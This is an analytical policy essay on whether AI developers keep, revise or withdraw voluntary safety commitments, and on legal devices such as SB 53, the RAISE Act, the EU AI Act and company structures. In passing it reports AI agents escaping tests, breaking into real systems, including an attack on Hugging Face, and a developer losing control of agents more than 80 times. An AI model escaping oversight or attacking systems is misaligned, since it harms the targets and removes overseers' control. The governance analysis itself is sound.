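OpenAI did not publish a revised version of its 2023 pledge, and the original was hard to check because OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it had secured or how much it would provide each year. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that safety research elsewhere in the company counts towards it. Constantin's August article on the framework put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. This matches the figure in the pledge only by coincidence, since that computing power goes towards monitoring the company's models and the pledge was for research.

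### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

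METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in 2025, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft by the deadline for releasing a framework. Zhipu also signed the commitments, but two years later it had published no framework for GLM-5.2.

Anthropic published its framework on time, but its 2026 revision is hard to reconcile with the commitment it signed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds and may include competitors' conduct in them. The text allows that reading, but the commitment would then constrain companies very little.

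### What compliance studies have found

Individual cases attract attention because something went wrong, so systematic counts are a useful check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The scores were based on public evidence that companies had taken the specific actions each commitment involved. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero on that commitment.

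Because the study relied on public evidence, a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. Companies have the best reasons to keep quiet about security. The scores are therefore a lower limit on what companies did, and a fairer measure of what outsiders could verify.

The safety organisation SaferAI scored twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure the quality of the frameworks rather than compliance, since a company can keep every promise in a weak framework.

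Anthropic also reviewed itself after the first year of its policy and reported four shortcomings. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of the four had created much risk. It has since committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

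### Commitments that developers kept or strengthened

Anthropic has kept some of its commitments. It built the filters that ASL-3 required and has kept them in place since May 2025. In late 2025 it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model that clearly surpassed Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Later that month it set a public goal of finding weaknesses in its own filters, by January 2027, at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal in October 2026.

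After abandoning the pause commitment, Anthropic also gave outsiders more power to check its work. Version 3.2 let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company. However, version 3.4 reduced the number of employees entitled to an unredacted risk report from nearly all staff to a minimum of 200. Anthropic said it did this because the material was sensitive.

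In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve safety and security, which was roughly what the company was no longer obliged to do. He said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay to the next model's training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to a release. Johnson also quotes passages that mention a paused general release and limits on employees' use of another model.

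OpenAI made a similar decision. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) summarised a company post in which OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that doing so had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Developers are still making new voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

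### How well the three conditions fit

Elastic could withdraw its promise because it had a motive and sole control, and nobody could enforce the promise against it. The same conditions apply to most of these safety commitments.

| Commitment | Motive to withdraw | Who controlled it | Outside enforcer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause | Rivals could overtake it | Anthropic's board | None | Withdrawn in 2026 |
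| OpenAI's limits on deployment | Rivals might use weaker safeguards | OpenAI | None | Kept, with an exception for competitors |
| Google's list of forbidden uses | Defence work and competition | Google | None | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Its products needed the same chips | OpenAI | None | Reportedly not delivered |
| Seoul commitments | The cost of writing and following a framework | No single company, but each wrote its own framework | None | Twelve of twenty companies published a framework |
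| Anthropic's filter-testing goal | Weak, as the work also protects its products | Anthropic | None | Met early |

The last two conditions barely vary, so they cannot explain why some commitments survived and others did not. Motive explains the difference better. Anthropic met its filter-testing goal, which was a small burden compared with a pause, in the same year that it withdrew the pause commitment. Elastic's treatment of Logstash followed the same pattern.

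A developer's motives for pausing can change quickly. The delays of late 2026 followed a summer in which models from several developers had escaped from tests and in some cases broken into real systems. Those incidents made pausing easier to defend, and perhaps less costly. Anthropic's shares began trading in the same month as Amodei's announcement and rose about 7% after it. Investors did not obviously punish the company, though one day's trading is weak evidence. Because the delay was voluntary, Anthropic could drop it as easily as it had adopted it.

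### The case for revising a commitment

The developers' best defence is that they wrote the early policies before anyone knew how to measure the risks. In 2023 Anthropic committed to repeating its evaluations every three months, but it later extended the interval to six months after finding that the schedule pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. It had also set a threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive independently, then concluded that this level did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. A company that could not correct such mistakes would waste effort on minor dangers and might miss serious ones.

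Anthropic had left its highest safety levels largely undefined, so it also had the less honest option of writing easy requirements for them and claiming to comply. It wrote that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit, and instead stated openly what it would no longer promise. Version 3.4 gives readers a more accurate idea of what Anthropic will do in a race than version 2.2 did.

Its argument that acting alone may not help can be put as a condition. A pause by one developer reduces total risk only if

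S > L

where S is the risk that its own models would have added during the pause, and L is the extra risk that arises because less careful developers gain ground. If L is larger, an unconditional promise to pause could make the world more dangerous.

Nobody can measure either quantity, and Anthropic's own account of its influence makes L harder to estimate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a responsible company pulls its competitors towards better conduct, which it calls a race to the top. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. If competitors copy good practices, some might also copy a pause, which would make L smaller, but they might equally copy Anthropic's retreat. Other major developers supported Amodei when he called for slower development in September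 2026 (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Anthropic's pessimism in February about acting alone may therefore have been too strong, although the summer's incidents had changed many people's minds by then.

The two defences do not cover every case. Better measurement could justify a new biological threshold, but Google needed no measurements to know whether it was building a weapon. Uncertainty about thresholds also does not explain why OpenAI's researchers reportedly went without computing power.

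### Revision or breach

According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word by dropping its pause commitment, and some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. Anthropic responds that the policy was always a "living document". Whether a change is a fair revision or a breach depends on whether the developer had reserved the right to make it, how much notice it gave and whether the change reduced protection.

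| Change | Right to revise stated beforehand | Notice | Protection on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Yes | Announced with reasons on the day it took effect | Fell |
| OpenAI adds its clause on competitors | Yes | Announced with its conditions | Fell in one situation |
| Google removes its list of forbidden uses | Yes, the 2018 page warned that the list might change | New principles announced, removal not highlighted | Fell |
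| OpenAI does not deliver the computing power | No | None | Fell, if the reports are right |

Besides reserving a general right to make changes, Anthropic included a footnote in its 2024 and 2025 policies that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The pause was therefore never quite unconditional, but Anthropic changed the rule in 2026 before the footnote's condition had been met.

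A general right to revise is a weak defence by itself, because it would excuse any change. People who read that Anthropic would update the policy as it learned more could reasonably expect changes to the tests and thresholds, but had less reason to expect the company to give up the central commitment because of competition. Some also recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy in conversation as binding on the company.

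Anthropic published the full text of its revised policy, its reasons and a record of past versions, which is more than Google did. But its policy only requires it to publish a new version "prior to or on" the date it takes effect, so it can change a commitment with no warning. By contrast, Elastic's users had a few weeks between the announcement and the first release under the new licence.

Weaker written commitments may not have reduced protection in practice. Anthropic had never triggered its pause commitment, and it kept its ASL-3 safeguards after removing that commitment. The public mainly lost assurance that Anthropic would pause in a future emergency, when it would have the strongest commercial reasons to continue.

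On these tests, the changes to Anthropic's evaluation schedule were ordinary revisions. OpenAI's clause on competitors is close to one, because the company attached conditions that outsiders could hold it to. Anthropic did not break its policy's rules for changes when it dropped the pause commitment, but it withdrew something many people had relied on. If Fortune's account is right, OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it had pledged is the clearest breach, because the company neither reserved a right to change the pledge nor announced a change.

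### What could take the place of a fork

People unhappy with a weakened safety commitment have no equivalent of OpenSearch to move to, though departing staff and competitors can do some of what a fork does.

Employees can leave and found another company. Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, and he writes that they hoped to reduce risk across the industry by building AI carefully. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. More recently, some safety researchers have broken with Anthropic. According to Nolan's November article, Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

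A new company can make a promise that an older one dropped, but the promise covers only its own models. OpenAI continued to train powerful models after Anthropic's founders left, and now had another competitor. Amodei thinks a leading company has more influence on safety, but acknowledges that it also accelerates the field. Starting a leading AI company also costs far more than Amazon's fork did.

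A competitor can also adopt a standard that its original developer abandons. OpenAI's 2025 framework introduced reports on capabilities and safeguards similar to Anthropic's, and credited Anthropic's policy in a footnote. The framework also required OpenAI to halt at the Critical level. That requirement was still in place when Anthropic gave up its own pause commitment, but it applied only to OpenAI's models.

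Recruitment can spread standards between companies. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Competition for staff could also hurt a company that abandoned a commitment, if enough of its employees cared and had somewhere better to go.

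However, most of the people a safety commitment protects are not the developer's customers. A business that disliked Elastic's new licence could install OpenSearch and stop depending on Elastic, but a hospital whose network is vulnerable to attack by a new model can't protect itself by buying from a more careful developer, because the attacker chooses which model to use.

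## Devices that make a commitment harder to withdraw

The public can't escape a weakened safety policy by switching developers, so protecting the public depends on making the policy harder to weaken. Elastic withdrew its promise when it had a motive and sole control, and nobody could enforce the promise. Outsiders can rarely remove a company's motive, but some legal devices reduce its control or give somebody else the power to enforce its promises. Programmers have used several of these devices for decades, and lawmakers have recently begun applying others to AI developers.

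### Devices for software projects

| Device | What it binds | Who can enforce it | How the owner can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor certificate in place of a CLA | The licence on each outside contribution | The contributor | Put new terms on new versions, if the licence is permissive |
| Copyleft with many copyright holders | Every later version that contains their code | Any of the holders | Get every holder's consent or replace the code |
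| Transfer to a foundation | The name, the official project and its future licence | The foundation | Persuade the foundation, or start again under another name |
| Licence that turns open after a fixed period | Each version already released | Anyone with a copy | Leave the clause out of the next version |

Amazon used the first of these for OpenSearch, which asks contributors for a Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement devised by the Linux kernel's developers. Contributors add a line with their name and email address to each change, certifying that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's open source licence. The project's owner receives the code under that same licence, so it gets the same rights as everyone else.

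DeVault (2021), in *The Developer Certificate of Origin is a great alternative to a CLA*, praised Amazon's choice and thought it would make changing the licence later very difficult. This overstates the difficulty for a project under Apache 2.0, because Amazon could still put new terms on a new version, as Elastic did.

The certificate works much better with copyleft. The Linux kernel, which has many copyright holders, has stayed under version 2 of the GPL since 1992, even after version 3 came out in 2007. A project can still change such a licence with enough patience. The makers of the media player VLC moved most of its code from the GPL to a less demanding licence by tracing contributors and asking for their consent. A company that wanted to close its code would probably meet more refusals than VLC did, because VLC was loosening its terms.

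Foster also recommends the certificate, along with neutral foundations and leaders from several organisations. Since the Linux Foundation took over OpenSearch, Amazon can no longer close the official project by itself. Amazon could still build a closed product from the code under another name.

A dispute in 2025 tested this device. Synadia had given its messaging software, NATS, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation, in 2018. In April 2025 it asked for the project back and planned to move the server to the Business Source License. The foundation refused. But Synadia's commitment was only partial. It had kept the registered trademarks, which gave it something to bargain with. In a settlement the following month, Synadia assigned the trademarks to the Linux Foundation, and NATS stayed under Apache 2.0.

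Licences that turn open after a delay protect each version separately. Under the Business Source License, the owner names a date, at most four years after release, when the version becomes open source. HashiCorp published its first restricted version of Terraform in October 2023, so anyone may use that version under Terraform's old open source licence from October 2027. HashiCorp can't cancel this for copies it has already released, but it can release later versions without a conversion date. Cockroach Labs did this with its database, CockroachDB. From 2019 each version moved to the Apache licence after three years, but in late 2024 the company put new versions under a proprietary licence with no such date.

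A model developer could write the same kind of clause and give up very little. If Mozilla's trend for open models continued, after two years new ones would handle tasks about 70 times as long. Even at the slower rate of closed models, they would handle tasks about 20 times as long. A host that received full rights to K3 in 2028 would therefore have little to sell. The clause would be more valuable to researchers and to companies with simple, stable tasks.

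### Open source tools for testing AI

Some AI safety work is ordinary software, and the Elastic comparison fits it closely. UK AISI released Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests of AI models, under the permissive MIT licence in May 2024. Anthropic released Petri, which is built on Inspect, under the same licence in October 2025. Petri has one model hold long simulated conversations with the model under test and another score the transcripts for signs of bad behaviour.

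The owner of either tool could release its next version on closed terms, as Elastic did, but could not take back the copies people already had. A fork would be fairly easy to fund because it would need a few engineers rather than a training budget, and other developers, government institutes and testing companies would all have some reason to contribute. UK AISI has little motive to close Inspect, because it has no hosting business to protect. But it depends on a public budget, and the licence doesn't oblige it to keep maintaining Inspect.

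A change of owner seems a more likely problem than a change of licence. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a start-up whose open source program checks AI applications for security flaws, and said it expected to keep developing the open version. That is a statement of intention, much like Amazon's in 2019 that it did not intend to fork Elasticsearch. Promptfoo's MIT licence lets anyone continue developing the existing code, but it doesn't give outsiders a say in which tests OpenAI pays for, including tests that might make OpenAI's own products look bad. Moving a tool to a foundation would help, since a committee from several organisations would decide what went into it.

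### California's SB 53

People can't keep using a copy of a safety framework as they can with software, so the devices used for software commitments don't easily apply to it. Lawmakers have instead required developers to follow what they publish.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally.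 When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards and weaken them later. A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but neither the change nor the justification needs anyone's approval. The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a company could weaken a safeguard and explain it a month later. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law doesn't define a material modification, so the company initially judges whether it has to explain a change.

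The law is stricter about breaking a framework that is still in force. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, but only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Employees get some enforcement power, which matters because outsiders often can't see whether a developer is following its framework. If staff who assess or manage serious incidents report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, the developer may not punish them for it. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

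The first public allegation came within weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking, but replied that the extra safeguards were needed only when a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the documents ambiguous.

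A second dispute is harder to attribute to wording. In May OpenAI published a separate document for the new law, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied.

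Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring, at a minimum, that developers adopt a plan of their choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it." On that reading, OpenAI could have avoided the second dispute by deleting the tiers from its framework and publishing a reason. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complains more broadly that developers write the standards others judge them by.

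California's SB 53 also did not cover the most prominent incident of its first year, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The state decided that the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the episode meets one of the law's other definitions.

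### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Polk, large developers will have to implement, publish and follow frameworks, as they do in California.

The amendments weakened New York's RAISE Act. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version omits this ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

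New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but differs in a few important ways, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). One difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. A developer can presumably still weaken its own policy under RAISE, but the department might be able to require earlier notice of the change or a fuller explanation.

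The European Union goes further, because its AI Act imposes a duty that doesn't depend on what a company has promised. The developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write and follow a framework, record how and why they change it, and give the EU's AI Office the full text of any update within five business days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

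A company that leaves the code is still bound by the Act. If it weakened its framework until the framework no longer dealt adequately with a serious risk, the company could break the law even if it had announced the change openly. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since 2 August 2026, though it doesn't appear to have done so yet. How much the duty restrains developers will depend on what the Commission accepts as adequate.

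| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August |
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| Is there a duty beyond the framework to reduce risk? | No | No | Yes |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
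| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Whether federal law will displace the state laws

The state laws are also commitments that could be withdrawn. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it, though no federal statute has done so yet. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order in December 2025, a White House framework in March and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in July. The order doesn't repeal those laws, but it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court.

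Congress could override state AI laws. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have done so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up much of SB 53 and RAISE. On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary that calls instead for a federal minimum, which would let states keep more protective laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and nobody yet knows which version, if either, will become law.

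Colorado has already retreated from its 2024 AI Act, even without a federal statute. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. A legislature can therefore reverse a commitment much as a company can, but Colorado needed a public vote in both chambers and the governor's signature, while a company needs only its own board's agreement.

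### False statements and announced changes

General consumer protection law applies to AI developers even in states without an AI law. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The commission hasn't accused either company of deception.

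If a developer says it monitors every test of its experimental models and it doesn't, the statement is false when made, and investigators can check it against the company's records. Deception is harder to prove when a company says it will pause training if its safeguards fall behind, then announces two years later that it no longer will. The original statement may have been an honest account of its plans. The government would have to show that the company never meant to pause, or that it had already abandoned the plan while still advertising it. Once the company has announced the change, customers who read the announcement are no longer misled about what it will do.

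The law protects some people who acted before the change. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised customers that it would not rent out their personal information. The company rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. The commission alleged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair, and the company settled. Gateway could have used the new terms for new customers. Similarly, Elastic could set new terms for Elasticsearch 7.11 but could not change those of version 7.10. A customer who paid in advance for a model because of a specific safety promise might have a similar argument, but most people whom a pause would protect have bought nothing.

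State cases follow the same pattern. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive trade practices law, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The state claimed that OpenAI had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Action News Jax, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has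 yet ruled on these claims.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The nuisance claim fills a gap in deception law because it can cover victims who weren't deceived, such as a hospital that suffers an attack but never read OpenAI's assurances.

Private groups are also trying the unfair competition law. In November four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, seeking a court order rather than damages (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so the case could help show what others can enforce. Unlike Bonta, private claimants under the unfair competition law must show that they have lost money or property.

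A successful case can also produce a firmer commitment than the one the company broke. FTC settlements usually come with a 20-year order that the company can't revise without the commission's consent.

### Contracts with customers

A developer could put its safety framework into its contracts. A large customer might require the developer to follow the version in force at signing, give 90 days' notice before weakening it, and let the customer leave with a refund if it does. The developer could then change the policy for that customer only by agreement or at renewal, and the customer could sue without waiting for an attorney general to act.

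How well a customer contract protects a safety commitment depends on its drafting. If the contract refers to the developer's safety framework "as updated from time to time", the customer has agreed in advance to every change. A customer may also struggle to prove a loss. If a developer weakened its filters against biological weapons, a bank that used the model to summarise documents would get the same summaries as before. A right to cancel or a fixed payment for breach removes the need to prove a loss. But customers can waive these rights in return for a discount, and the people most at risk have no say in the negotiation.

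Governments also buy AI and could ask for such terms on the public's behalf. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set conditions for their own purchases. But a government contract can also weaken a commitment. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so such a contract could, in principle, exempt the developer from part of what California requires.

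### Company structures

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the business affects. This gives directors a legal defence if they make a safety decision that reduces profits. It doesn't oblige them to make such a decision, because they decide how much weight to give each interest.

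Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance their financial interests with its public purpose. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Shareholders have rarely, if ever, used this right to force a company to put its public purpose first, and they can vote to give up public benefit status.

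Anthropic added a second layer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets it choose some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would eventually choose a majority of the board, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

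The trust had its most relevant test in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The trust did not stop the change. The trustees may have agreed with it, since their task is to judge what serves the company's mission, not to preserve particular wording. A body like this protects the public only when its members disagree with management and are willing to act on that disagreement.

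OpenAI's structure gives outsiders a larger role. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for not opposing the plan. A non-profit foundation kept control of the company, and its safety committee kept the authority to stop a release. On safety questions, directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI made these commitments to officials who can take it to court, so they are harder to revise quietly than commitments on a web page. However, they bind OpenAI only to a process, and the committee can still approve a risky model.

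### A European incentive for open licences

Regulators can also reward a commitment. The EU's AI Act exempts the developers of some open models from preparing detailed technical documentation for regulators and documentation for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer has to release the model under a free and open source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it, and publish the weights and information about the model's design and use.

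A model can lose the exemption if its licence is too restrictive. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 list examples of disqualifying terms, including limits on the number of users and requiring a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Moonshot's terms for K3 and Amazon's for Ergo both require large hosts to sign a separate agreement, so neither licence is likely to qualify. Zhipu has a slightly better argument for GLM-5.3, because the guidelines allow proportionate restrictions that guard against serious risks to public safety, but it would have to explain why a security review should depend on a host's revenue. Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer are released under Apache 2.0, which has no disqualifying terms.

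The licence makes little difference for the largest models, because the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter used, so a model that uses 104 billion parameters per token, as K3 does, passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3 is very probably over the threshold. A model with 31 billion parameters, the size of Gemma 4, would need about 54 trillion tokens to reach it. The exemption therefore rewards open licences mainly on small models, which developers were already releasing under such licences. It also applies to each model separately, so a developer that restricted its next release would lose the benefit only for that release.

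SB 53 probably doesn't apply to K3. Its threshold is ten times higher, and K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, or a lot of later training, to meet it.

### Whether binding terms discourage promises

If courts had been able to hold Elastic to "we never will", its lawyers would probably have removed the sentence before publication. Likewise, an AI developer that can be fined for breaking its safety framework has a reason to write a vague one.

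There is some evidence that this is happening. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and now has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it says sets out how its practices meet particular legal requirements. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating the documents lets a company keep its more ambitious statements out of the one it is legally required to follow, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers them.

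The objection is weaker against a law that requires every large developer to publish something. A cautious lawyer can advise a developer to publish nothing under a purely voluntary system, but SB 53 requires it to describe its thresholds and safeguards, which readers can compare with its competitors'. The EU's duty to reduce risk also limits what a company gains from vague wording, because the duty applies whatever the company's framework contains.

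The penalties so far are also too small to deter a company from promising much. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and a developer at that threshold takes in about $58 million in six weeks. If keeping a promise to delay a model for six weeks cost only a tenth of that, the company would lose $5.8 million, more than five times the maximum penalty for one violation. The fine matters even less to larger companies, although a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and forces a company to hand over documents.

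Developers may want binding rules if they apply to everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked in August 2026 for the law to go further. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That may be part of the motive, but a common rule would also ease the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause.

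A company that fears an open-ended promise can make a narrower one whose cost its lawyers could estimate. It could commit to a safeguard for twelve months and put that in its customer contracts, or promise 90 days' notice before weakening a threshold. Zhipu and Moonshot kept promises of this kind when they published weights by the dates they had set. A notice period would give employees, customers and regulators three months to object while the old policy was still in force, though it would not stop a determined company.
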